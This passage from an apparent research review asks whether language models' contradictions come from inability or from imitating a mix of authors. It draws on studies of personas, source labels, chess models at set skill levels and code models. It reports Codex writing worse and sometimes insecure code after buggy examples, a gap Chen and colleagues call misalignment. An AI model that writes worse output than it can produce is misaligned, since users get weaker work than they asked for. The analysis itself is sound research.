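Inability explains almost none of the contradictions in this experiment, because the propositions are arbitrary and equally hard, and the network learned both sets. The O-type authors also make it harder to treat disagreement within one speaker as a sign of inability, because they contradict themselves within a single article and a perfect imitator would too.

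Andreas acknowledges that people do not write lists of random facts and that real models infer authors less cleanly. But he describes a similar result with real text, from Alec Radford and colleagues in 2017. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews but withheld the star ratings, which record what each author thought of the product. A single unit in the network still came to track whether a review was favourable. On film reviews from another site, it predicted whether the rating was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit's value made the network write praise or complaints, depending on the value.

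Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied how a one-layer model learns to tell true text from false. Its training text grouped true statements with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The model memorised individual facts within a few training steps. Much later, it learned to separate true statements from false ones internally, which improved its predictions of what came next. A model trained only briefly could therefore have memorised the facts without yet being able to tell a reliable author from an unreliable one.

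### When truthful authors form a group

In Andreas's encyclopedia, no author is right or wrong. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, added a correct answer and asked when a model can recognise an author as truthful in general. They suggested that this requires truthful authors to share features. They call a group of authors with shared features a persona.

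They tested this with invented arithmetic. Each operator, a symbol that combines two numbers, has a true reading and a false one. If the true reading is addition and the false one is subtraction, applying the operator to 3 and 2 gives 5 or 1. Each line of training text names an agent and gives an equation by that agent. For every operator, an agent has a fixed probability of using the true reading, which is between 80% and 100% for truthful agents and between 0% and 20% for untruthful ones. An agent who is right 90% of the time will contradict itself on 18% of repeated equations and will contradict an agent who is right 10% of the time on 82% of them.

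Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on two kinds of corpus, each made of equations written by seven agents with four operators. Agents A, B and C used all four operators. D to G never used the fourth, so the model had to predict how they would read it. In the first corpus, A and B were truthful on every operator and C was untruthful on every operator, so truthful agents formed a group. In the second, A, B and C were each truthful on only two operators, with little overlap. Each of D to G behaved the same way in both corpora, ranging from D, which was untruthful on all three operators it used, to G, which was truthful on all three.

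With the first corpus, the model predicted that G would use the true reading of the fourth operator and D the false one. Its predictions for E and F, who were truthful on some operators and not others, varied more between runs. With the second corpus, this pattern did not appear, and the model tended to predict that G would use the false reading. This was apparently because the agent most like G in that corpus agreed with G on two operators but used the false reading of the fourth.

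The model saw the true reading of the fourth operator in both corpora, but whether it used that reading for G depended on how the other authors' beliefs fitted together. The same model design generalised from an author's record only when the training data grouped the authors usefully.

Joshi and colleagues then probed the internal state of a model trained on the first corpus, just before it answered. One probe recovered the true answer to equations with the fourth operator 92–100% of the time, depending on the agent, and another recovered the false answer 79–96% of the time. Control probes recovered the result of an unrelated operation only 24–48% of the time. The model had apparently computed both answers for every agent and then output one of them, so in this setting a false answer does not mean that the model lacks the true one.

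The arithmetic is easier than real text in two ways. Each equation names its agent, and the true and false answers are about equally hard to compute. In real text, a misconception may be much simpler than the truth, so a model might never learn the truth.

To see whether something similar happens in a real chat model, Joshi and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They further trained Alpaca, an early model post-trained to follow instructions, on true answers to 80% of the questions. On the other 164 questions, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. When they trained it on false answers instead, the share fell to 10%. The facts in the training questions did not help with the test questions. For example, knowing that blood type does not affect personality does not help a model judge whether one day's weather is evidence about the climate.

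Practice at answering questions does not explain the gain. The same amount of training on TriviaQA (trivia questions) lowered the share of truthful answers to 24%, and training on MS MARCO (search queries) left it at 38%. Training on a fifth of the TruthfulQA data worked as well as training on four fifths. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training moved the model towards a truthful persona it already had, which would mean the model was already able to answer many of the questions it had got wrong.

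Part of the gain, however, may have come from the model learning to deny things more often. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. When they tested the model on misconceptions from another benchmark, training on true answers raised the share of truthful answers only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The effect of training therefore carried over to new material more clearly for false answers than for true ones.

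### Planting both answers

Joshi and colleagues assigned an agent to every equation. If two kinds of author answer the same question and nothing reveals which one is writing, a model that imitates them perfectly should give each answer as often as it occurs in the training data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models do this or favour the correct answer. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The errors were random in some corpora, while in others a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem, as if a second author had learned the method wrongly.

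Researchers usually score such a model by checking whether it gives the correct solution a higher probability than the incorrect one. Krestnikov shows that this can be misleading. If there are ten possible errors and the model cannot predict which one will occur, a perfect imitator gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%. The correct solution then has the higher probability in every comparison, even though the model does not favour it over errors as a whole. Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of all the possible errors, and on this measure a perfect imitator gives the correct solution exactly half of the total.

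With random errors, the correct solution received 59.0% of the total in a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns). In the usual comparison, it won 87.4% of the time. When the errors instead followed a single false rule, the correct solution received 48.8%, or 49.3% when both solutions were equally long. The model gave the consistent false author about as much weight as the correct one, so two random samples would conflict about half the time. Frequency also mattered, since the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs when 80% of the solutions followed the false rule.

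Krestnikov's larger models come close to separating the two explanations. A model with 474 million parameters, trained on a mixture of correct solutions and solutions that followed one false rule, assigned 49.9% of the total probability to the correct solution. A model of the same size, trained on the same kind of problems with only correct solutions, assigned it 97.2%. A model of that size could therefore learn to solve the problems, so the first model's contradictions came from its training text.

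The result for random errors fits what Abreu and colleagues found with simulated experts. It also fits *Transcendence*, in which chess models at low temperature outplayed the people whose games they had learned from. Independent errors are spread over many wrong answers, while shared errors accumulate on the same one. To test a way around shared errors, Abreu and colleagues divided their facts into 5,000 clusters and varied how closely each expert kept to the clusters it knew. With enough experts who mostly kept to what they knew, the model was accurate even though each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts.

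Errors can compete with the truth without following a single rule. In another of Krestnikov's experiments, one visible digit of the problem determined which of about ten errors appeared. The correct solution's share was 43.4%, down from 54.9% when the error was random. He could not tell whether the model had moved towards the false answers or had only become less sure of the correct one. In an exception to the main result, the correct solution received 55.6% when a false rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

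Models already trained on a lot of ordinary text favor some authors over others when their texts conflict. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting sets of biographies for them, each in a different style. After fine-tuning on both, Meta's Llama 2 7B preferred facts from newspaper-style biographies to those from novel-style ones 63.9% of the time, and facts from well-spelled biographies to those from badly spelled ones 59.5% of the time. In a separate family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

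When test sentences were written in the style of a novel, the model still preferred the newspaper's version of the facts 64.8% of the time. If it had simply stored two speakers, that style should have made it prefer the novelist's version. The style of the training texts did affect which facts the model learned best.

Li, Cao and colleagues suspected that models favour styles whose content usually agrees with other text. They tested this with the names of invented newspapers. When other texts supported two newspapers equally, the model showed almost no preference. When most of the other texts agreed with one newspaper, the model also came to prefer that newspaper's version of new facts.

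Other researchers have trained models on conflicting versions of individual facts. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continues the training of existing models on true and false versions of the same facts, with the false share set between 10% and 100%, and tracks which version the model prefers. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses pairs of biographies that differ in one detail, such as the person's university. These designs measure how a model handles a conflict, but they do not test for a mixture of speakers unless many of the false versions come from the same author.

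### Labelling real sources

Real training text usually comes with one clue to its author, the web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with this method, MeCo, averaged 56.7% across ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for a model trained the ordinary way on the same amount of text. The ordinary model needed 50% more text to match it.

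The labels also worked as speaker cues. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model answered 60.9% of questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. With no address, it scored 54.7%, so most of the gap came from the trivia site's address raising the score. The questions were identical, so the model must have answered at least 7.3% of them differently depending on the supposed source.

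Replacing each website's name with a random string during training did not change the average score, so the benefit was due to marking which documents came from the same website. This agrees with the arithmetic experiment, where the agents' names were also meaningless. But a website is a crude substitute for a speaker, because thousands of people may post on one forum.

Labels can also stop a model from learning to recognise a source without them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on text generated from 32 artificial grammars. Five two-way choices determined which grammar produced a sequence, and labels on half of the training sequences revealed one, three or all five of the choices. The researchers then gave the models the beginning of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether their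 completions were grammatical.

| Choices revealed by the labels | First 5 symbols given | First 10 given | First 25 given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Given only five symbols, the models trained with the most detailed labels failed almost completely, and probes of their activations could identify the grammar no better than chance. With longer openings, these models caught up, and some did better than the model trained without labels. The failures were sequences that no mixture of the grammars' rules allowed. Switching from one speaker to another can't explain them, because the scoring accepted sequences that mixed the rules of different grammars. The models lacked the ability to work out who was writing, which other models of the same size had learned.

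Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a milder version of this with real web text. Their model trained with full web addresses beat an ordinary one by 1.1 percentage points when the prompt included five worked examples, but by only 0.2 points when it included none. They also tried MeCo's training schedule but did not reproduce its benefit, perhaps because their data and test suite were different.

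A source's record can also affect how much a model learns from it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases. They trained models on definitions of these aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and on separate questions and answers about what xyz did or where xyz lived. Each definition began with one of two random strings that served as the names of two sources. The first source's definitions always fitted the answers to the questions, and the second's never did.

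The researchers then trained the model on new definitions from both sources, without any questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had come from the reliable source. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size. It remains unexplained why, on one of the tests, the model learned definitions from a completely new source better than those from the reliable one. When the researchers combined the two stages of training, the model learned the reliable source's definitions better.

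This finding complicates the mixture explanation. When the model answered a question about an alias, a probe could not identify which source had defined it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that the source's reputation probably had its effect during training, rather than through the model looking up the source when answering and then deciding whether to believe it. If that also happens with real text, some speakers' beliefs may be only weakly present in the model, and no speaker cue will fully bring them back. A speaker's weight in the mixture would then depend on training as well as on the prompt.

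Models handle sources differently when the conflicting documents are in the prompt. In *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), chat models could correctly say which sources were more trustworthy but often repeated claims from the untrustworthy ones.

### How much carries over to deployed models

In all the experiments with invented authors, the researchers decided how much the authors disagreed, and that largely determined how often the model contradicted itself. Andreas had his three types of author write equal shares of the encyclopedia, so a perfect imitator producing two articles would write them as different types of author two thirds of the time. If A-type authors had written 95% of the encyclopedia and the other two types had split the rest, that figure would have been only about 10%.

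The experiments establish that a mixture of authors can make a model contradict itself on questions it is able to answer, but nobody knows what share of a deployed chatbot's contradictions arise that way. The chatbot's training text has a vast number of authors who agree about most things, and post-training changes how much weight each of them has. Many of the questions people ask it are also harder than recalling an arbitrary proposition, so inability could cause more contradictions than it did with the encyclopedia.

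## Chess models that play the same position at different skill levels

Chess gives researchers real authors whose skill has been measured, as an alternative to invented authors whose beliefs they already know. Chess sites give every player a rating, usually an Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Maia-2* that a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time, and that some players on the site they studied are 2,600 points apart. Chess engines, programs that play far better than any human, can grade each move. Researchers can also present the same position many times and change only who is supposed to be playing.

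A move is in effect an answer to the question of which move is best. Two different moves may both be good, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But if an engine rates one as the best move and the other as a blunder (a serious mistake), they cannot both be right.

Chess programs can also contradict themselves without imitating anybody. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine that learned by playing itself. They rotated and mirrored 200,000 positions without pawns, which cannot change who is winning. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the engine's evaluations of the same position differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. When the engine searched eight times as much, the number of failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. A mixture of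 human players cannot explain these failures. An experiment that tests for such a mixture has to show that a model's moves follow the skill of the player suggested to it.

### A model that estimates the players' skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on 16 million games from Lichess, a free chess site. Each game was a string of characters that recorded the moves, and the models learned only to predict the next character. Karvonen did not give them the rules, the board or the players' ratings. The larger model, with 16 layers, still made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

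Karvonen then trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether White's rating was below 1550 or above 2050. The best probe on the 16-layer model was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the best probe on a network of the same design with random weights. Some information about the players' skill is therefore easy to read from the moves, but training made it much easier to read.

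To test whether the model used this estimate, Karvonen computed a skill vector by averaging the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Adding this vector to the activations should make the model play better, and subtracting it should make the model play worse. In each condition, the model played 5,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, at its weakest setting, which is rated about 1300. Some games began normally and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the win rates, with a draw counted as half a win.

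| Model and start of game | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The random moves lowered the 16-layer model's performance by 52.9 percentage points, and the skill vector restored 26.5 of them, about half. The vector is the same in every position, so it cannot contain the right move for any particular position. The better moves must have come from an ability the model already had.

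Karvonen suggests that the model continued the game as a weak player would because random moves look like weak play. In support of this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. But the probe had only two possible outputs and was trained on games between people, so it might have classified any scrambled game as low-skill, even if the model was not imitating a weak player.

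The positions were also unfamiliar, which can weaken even a model that has no weak players to imitate. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a model only on moves that Stockfish chose. In tournaments against five weak settings of Stockfish, it came third of six in ordinary chess but fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. Its lead over the weakest setting shrank from 341 rating points to 117, which by the usual rating formula lowers its expected score against that setting from about 88% to 66%. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that another model taught by a chess engine had a rating of 2054 in ordinary fast games but only 1539 in Chess960.

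On Lichess, however, the model that Mészáros and colleagues trained had almost the same rating in both games. They suspect this is because people also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, whereas Stockfish searches for the best move in either game. Karvonen's opponent was Stockfish, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the loss he measured.

Unfamiliarity does not so easily explain why the skill vector helped much more after random moves than in normal games. This is the expected result if the model was already playing near its best in normal games but was playing as a weak player in scrambled ones. However, the vector may encode more than skill. Weak players' games probably contain more disorderly positions, so adding the vector may also make the later layers process a scrambled position more like an ordinary one. Testing the model on unfamiliar positions from games between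 strong players, such as Chess960 games between grandmasters, would help to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of imitating weak players. If the model also played badly there, and its skill probe still indicated strong players, imitation of weak players could not be the cause.

Karvonen reports the best of several settings for the vector, but picking the best setting could hardly produce a gain of 26.5 points. So about half of the loss was recoverable, whether the model had played worse because it inferred that the players were weak or because the positions were strange. The other half may remain because the model could not play some positions well, or because the vector captured skill imperfectly.

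### One network at eleven skill levels

Tang and colleagues built Maia-2, a network that takes a chess position and both players' ratings and predicts the move a person would make at those ratings. Changing the ratings but not the position shows whether the model would choose different moves, which win rates cannot show. Because Maia-2 learned from people's games, at a low rating it should predict the mistakes that weak players make.

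*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the original Maia, which used a separate network for each rating level. Two levels could therefore disagree just because their networks had learned different things. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in only about 1% of positions, compared with about 27% in Maia-2, which uses one network for all ratings.

Changing the rating of the player to move changes Maia-2's preferred move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating changes it in up to 6%. The weights, the position and the method of choosing a move stay the same, so these differences come entirely from the ratings. Sampling would also produce different moves at a single rating, which many different people share. Even given the rating, Maia-2 has a perplexity of about 4 on real moves, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing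 among four equally likely moves.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) investigates what happens inside Maia-2 when it plays at a low rating. One hypothesis was that the network represents less of what matters in the position at low ratings, and the other was that it represents the same facts but uses them differently when choosing a move.

They collected about 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating label, then switches to the best move at some higher label and plays it at every label above that. They counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. They also defined 172 concepts, which are yes/no facts that a program can compute from the board. One is whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once, which chess players call a fork. Another 128 are whether the piece on a particular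 square has more attackers than defenders. In 93.6% of the positions, the move at high ratings dealt with at least one of these facts that the move at low ratings did not.

For each concept and each of the 11 rating labels, Jiao and colleagues trained separate probes on the network's activations after each of its two transformer blocks, where the label has its effect. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second, compared with 50% for guessing. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between labels. Probes trained at the highest label were still about 93% accurate when tested at the lowest. Even when the network was about to lose a piece, its activations usually showed that the piece was under attack. These results count against the first hypothesis, at least for these concepts.

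They then tried to recover the best move from the activations at low ratings. Maia-2 uses the same output layer at every rating to convert a 1,024-number summary into a score for each possible move. They froze the rest of the network and retrained only this layer to choose the best move, separately for each of the 71 concepts (out of 172) that had enough suitable positions. In the lowest rating band, accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

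A second intervention changed Maia-2's activations but not its weights. It used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each concept, the researchers found the features that best indicated its presence and amplified up to 20 of them. As a control, they did the same with random features. The table shows how often Maia-2 chose the best move.

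| Rating label | Original | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Random features made almost no difference, so disturbing the activations is not enough to improve the moves. Amplifying the relevant features changed the accuracy of the earlier probes by less than one percentage point on average. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the evidence mainly supports the second hypothesis, though they do not claim it describes the only way Maia-2 adapts to a rating.

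### What the recovered moves prove

The choice of positions guaranteed part of this result. Maia-2 gets all of them right at the highest rating, so anyone could recover the best move by raising the rating. The experiment left out positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every rating, so the 82.8% does not estimate how often the model has the correct answer available when it makes a mistake. Tang and colleagues found that, as the rating rises, Maia-2 switches from a worse move to the best one and keeps to it in about 22% of positions. Roughly half of the positions of this kind that Jiao and colleagues collected began with a blunder. If the two sets of positions are similar, the result applies to about one position in nine.

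The new layer has nearly two million parameters and also learned the right moves during retraining, so it could have learned to correct the low-rating activations. To check this, Jiao and colleagues trained another version only on activations from the highest rating label. It still chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band, so what it learned at high ratings worked on low-rating activations it had never seen.

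A shortcut could still account for some of the gain. In the training positions for each concept, the best move always dealt with that concept. If the concept was a poorly defended enemy piece on a certain square, the layer could do well by favouring captures on that square. At the highest label, the original layer already chose the best move in every training position, so further training could only strengthen the preference for such moves. Jiao and colleagues found that each new layer helped with its own concept but was worse than the original on other concepts, except in the lowest rating band. They reasonably infer that they had not trained a generally stronger player, but a shortcut for each concept would produce the same pattern. Testing the new layers on positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every rating would help. If they solved those too, the training had probably added an ability.

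The feature experiment is less open to this objection, because a few amplified features contain much less information than a retrained layer. But the researchers chose features for a concept they knew was relevant in each position. This is a little like telling a novice that there is a fork on the board. The novice may then find it, which shows some understanding of forks, but might never have found it alone.

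Like probes on language models, these probes cannot show that the network uses the information they read. Maia-2's design also makes it likely that the probes' accuracy will be stable across ratings. Part of the network encodes the board before the rating label has any effect, so this encoding is the same at every rating. The transformer blocks then add to it, so a simple fact that was readable at the start would probably remain readable unless the blocks obscured it.

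All 172 concepts are also facts about the current board. A weak player may see every threat and still fail to work out what will happen three moves later. Tang and colleagues had earlier trained probes to read Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position, which depends on more than immediate threats. After the label took effect, these probes were more accurate at higher ratings, while probes for two simpler facts were not. So low ratings may reduce some kinds of knowledge inside the network and leave others intact.

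*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) reports a related change in Maia-3, a later network. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads, the components that combine information from different squares, and measured the effect on a move's score at ratings from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, the heads that mattered most tended to be deeper in the network. For knight forks, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers out of eight, even in positions where the fork was the preferred move at every rating. One early head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while the contributions of two later heads grew four to eight times. The rating therefore affects the calculations behind the choice of move as well as the choice itself.

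That makes the second hypothesis too simple as a general account, but lack of ability still does not explain these particular blunders. The same weights produce the best move under a different skill label, and the activations behind the blunder already contain much of the information needed to find that move. Jiao and colleagues similarly conclude that the mistakes of simulated pupils do not establish what the underlying model lacks.

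### A majority vote among players

Maia-2 receives a rating with every position. A model trained on games without ratings has to predict the moves of a mixed group of players, and how it chooses among those moves affects both its strength and its consistency. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained three such models on human games from Lichess. They used only games by players rated up to 1000 for the first model, up to 1300 for the second and up to 1500 for the third.

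At temperature 0.001, the first two played at a rating of about 1500. They were therefore stronger than anyone whose games they had learned from. At temperature 1 they were not. Zhang and colleagues prove why, on the assumption that every player is equally likely to be the one who moves in a given position. A perfect imitator then gives each move its average probability over the players, so its expected score $R$ is the average of theirs:

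$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{player}_i) \leq \max_i R(\text{player}_i)$$

A model that plays each move as often as its training players do earns their average score, which cannot exceed the best player's. At a low temperature it can score higher, because it favors the move with the most total support, as in a vote. Suppose two players each find the best move 40% of the time and blunder otherwise, but each makes a different blunder. The model learns to give the best move 40% probability and each blunder 30%. At temperature 1 it plays the best move 40% of the time, and two samples differ 66% of the time. At temperature zero it always plays the best move.

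Now suppose both players make the same blunder. The model gives the best move a probability of 40% and the blunder 60%, so two samples at temperature 1 differ 48% of the time, while at temperature zero the model always blunders. In both examples, lowering the temperature to zero removes every contradiction between samples, but in the second the model makes the same mistake every time. The model's knowledge doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe the effect as removing errors, and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

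The gain in actual games came from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning after a move by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits players who mostly make reasonable moves and occasionally make a serious mistake that others would avoid. The share of the model's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%, so most of its moves still differed from the engine's even though its choices had become almost perfectly consistent.

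The third model did not outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues think that the players rated up to 1500 were not diverse enough. In positions with more than 100 recorded moves, this group's moves varied less than those of the other two groups, so a vote could gain less from their disagreement. They could not measure the variation in rarer positions, which include most of the middle of the game.

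Limited ability might also explain the failure, since models of this size and training may struggle to play much better than 1500. Karvonen's 16-layer model had the same number of parameters, about 50 million, and learned from games with an average rating of 1690, which he judged to be above the model's level. Training a larger model on the same games would test this explanation. If the larger model exceeded 1500, lack of diversity could not fully explain the failure.

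### From a stated rating to an inferred speaker

Maia-2's rating label largely determines which level of player the network imitates, so experiments on it mainly show what move a player at each level would make. They show that one network can play a weak player's move in a position where it could play a better one, but not how often a language model infers from an ordinary question that it should imitate a weak speaker.

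Other chess models receive the rating in a form closer to language. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes a model whose input sequence begins with both players' ratings, followed by the moves of the game. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, attached a text encoder to a frozen chess network and trained the combination on written descriptions of real games. The network's moves then varied continuously with the rating in the description. Both models learned from games paired with the players' real ratings.

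Without effective training of this kind, a model may not adjust its play to a stated rating. *ChessGPT* (2023) reports that the quality of a chess language model's moves hardly changed when the rating in the prompt changed. The paper suggests that the model may have learned one average style of play for all ratings.

Ordinary text seldom states how competent its author is, so a language model has to estimate this from the text, as Karvonen's model did from the moves. The language model also has more to estimate, because competence can vary by subject. A single number describes a chess player's strength quite well, but a person who is reliable about chemistry may repeat myths about nutrition. A cue to an author's skill in one subject may therefore be a poor guide to what that author would say about another.

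## Buggy code and misleading questions as cues to the author

A language model trained on public code can predict it better by inferring the author's skill from earlier lines, because an author who has made several mistakes will probably make more. If a model's answers come from a mixture of speakers, poor code in the prompt should make it write poor code, even when it can do better. Misleading questions may work similarly. For example, a question about why organ donation is dangerous is most likely to appear in a text whose author believes that it is. Neither kind of cue includes an instruction to play a role, so obedience to such an instruction cannot explain a wrong answer.

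Programming makes such experiments easy to score, because a computer can run the model's program and check the results. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems. Each problem asks for a function, and an average of 7.7 tests check whether it works. The largest version of Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with a single attempt. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved 70.2% at least once. So on at least 41% of the problems, it wrote some programs that worked and some that did not. It may have had the skill but applied it unreliably, or it may have imitated good programmers in some attempts and bad ones in others.

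### Three earlier solutions, correct or buggy

To test whether earlier mistakes affect later code, Chen and colleagues took 30 of the problems and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each. They then tested Codex on 158 problems, trying each one after three examples with correct solutions, after three examples with buggy solutions, and with no examples. The examples were drawn at random from the 30 and never included the problem Codex had to solve.

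A hurried programmer might miss the bugs. One function should list the planets whose orbits lie between those of two given planets. The buggy version works for Jupiter and Neptune but returns an empty list for Earth and Mercury, because it assumes the planet nearer the Sun is given first. Another function should sort the letters within each word of a sentence, but one wrong letter in the code makes it sort the letters of the whole sentence.

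Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Larger models still solved more problems than smaller ones after seeing bugs, as McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling*, a study of tasks on which models get worse as they grow. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones.

This is close to what the mixture explanation predicts. The examples contain no solution to the new problem, so a model that could not solve it would gain little from correct ones. Correct examples may have helped compared with no examples because they show the model what a finished answer looks like. But buggy examples show this equally well, so seeing the format cannot explain the gap between correct and buggy examples.

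The growth of the gap is weaker evidence than the gap itself. If bugs reduced every model's successes by a fifth, a model that solves 10% of the problems would lose two percentage points and one that solves 30% would lose six. The gap would triple even though the models were equally sensitive to bugs. Chen and colleagues expected the problem to persist, and perhaps get worse, in larger models with more training.

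Chen and colleagues also tried putting the comment "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" before the new problem. This helped a little, but most of the problem remained. They assumed that light training could easily teach Codex to recognise such a comment. They concluded that Codex was misaligned in their sense, because it was capable of writing better code and of recognising when the user wanted it. However, Codex had been trained only to predict code, not to follow instructions. In ordinary code, a comment like this would also confirm that the earlier functions were faulty. Its small effect is therefore weak evidence about models later trained to follow instructions.

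Buggy examples might also hurt performance simply because they are unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues reply that such bugs are common in public code. This is reasonable for the kinds they chose, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos, because code with these bugs often runs without an error message but gives a wrong answer. However, they did not measure how familiar the prompts were. Individual bugs of this kind are common, but three carefully described functions in a row, each with one subtle bug, may not be. They also did not test examples damaged in a way that gives no clue about the author, which would have shown how much unfamiliarity alone matters.

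Codex may also have been imitating a pattern in the three examples, where a slightly wrong function follows each description, rather than a person. A name in a comment would be a cleaner cue to the author because it adds no faulty code. The kind of mistake would also be informative, since a model imitating a careless programmer should make more careless mistakes, such as off-by-one errors, but should not lose track of what the function is for.

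Codex could write poor code even when nothing in the prompt suggested a poor programmer. Chen and colleagues asked versions of different sizes to create encryption keys and settings. Many of the results were clearly insecure, with keys that were too short or a method that experts advise against. They found no robust trend in these failures across a more than tenfold range of model sizes. But the share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt rose from 13.2% for a model with 300 million parameters to 28.8% for one with 12 billion. Chen and colleagues suggest that the insecure code was a problem of alignment. The mixture explanation is also consistent with a larger model continuing to make a mistake that is common among authors. However, Chen and colleagues did not test whether a prompt suggesting a security expert would have produced better keys, so the models may have lacked the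 ability to choose safe settings.

### A bug in the function to be finished

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that looks similar but tests something else, because the bug was in the function that the model had to finish. They took correct solutions to HumanEval problems, changed one operator to its opposite, such as a plus to a minus, and cut the program off somewhere after the change. The model received the function's description and the faulty beginning, and had to write the rest.

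Four models with 350 million to 6 billion parameters completed 41.1–54.9% of the functions correctly when given a correct beginning, but only 0.5–3.1% when the beginning contained a bug. They did better with no beginning at all than with a buggy one, getting 3.9–9.3% of the functions right.

The bug also made the task harder, so these dramatic falls don't measure how far the models imitated a bad programmer. One of the functions reports whether a bank balance ever drops below zero. In the buggy version, the given lines subtract each deposit instead of adding it, and the model can't change those lines. It could still succeed by checking whether the reversed balance ever rises above zero, but few programmers would write that on purpose. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that a correct continuation may be difficult or even impossible.

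The difference between the two designs is easier to see in a formula. Let $C$ be the set of all continuations that pass the tests. The model's chance of success is

$$p(\text{success} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{y \in C} p(y \mid \text{context})$$

In the Codex experiment, bugs in earlier functions could change the probabilities $p(y \mid \text{context})$ but not $C$, because every program that would have solved the new problem still solved it. A bug inside the function also changes $C$, because the usual continuations stop working and success depends on unusual ones. So only the Codex design changes the apparent author while keeping the difficulty fixed.

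Dinh and colleagues' other results suggest that the models mostly did not imitate a bad programmer. When they examined failures by CodeGen 2B, the best-performing of their four models, they found that in 90% of the instances it had not reacted to the bug and had continued as if the beginning were correct. A model imitating a bad programmer should have added mistakes of its own.

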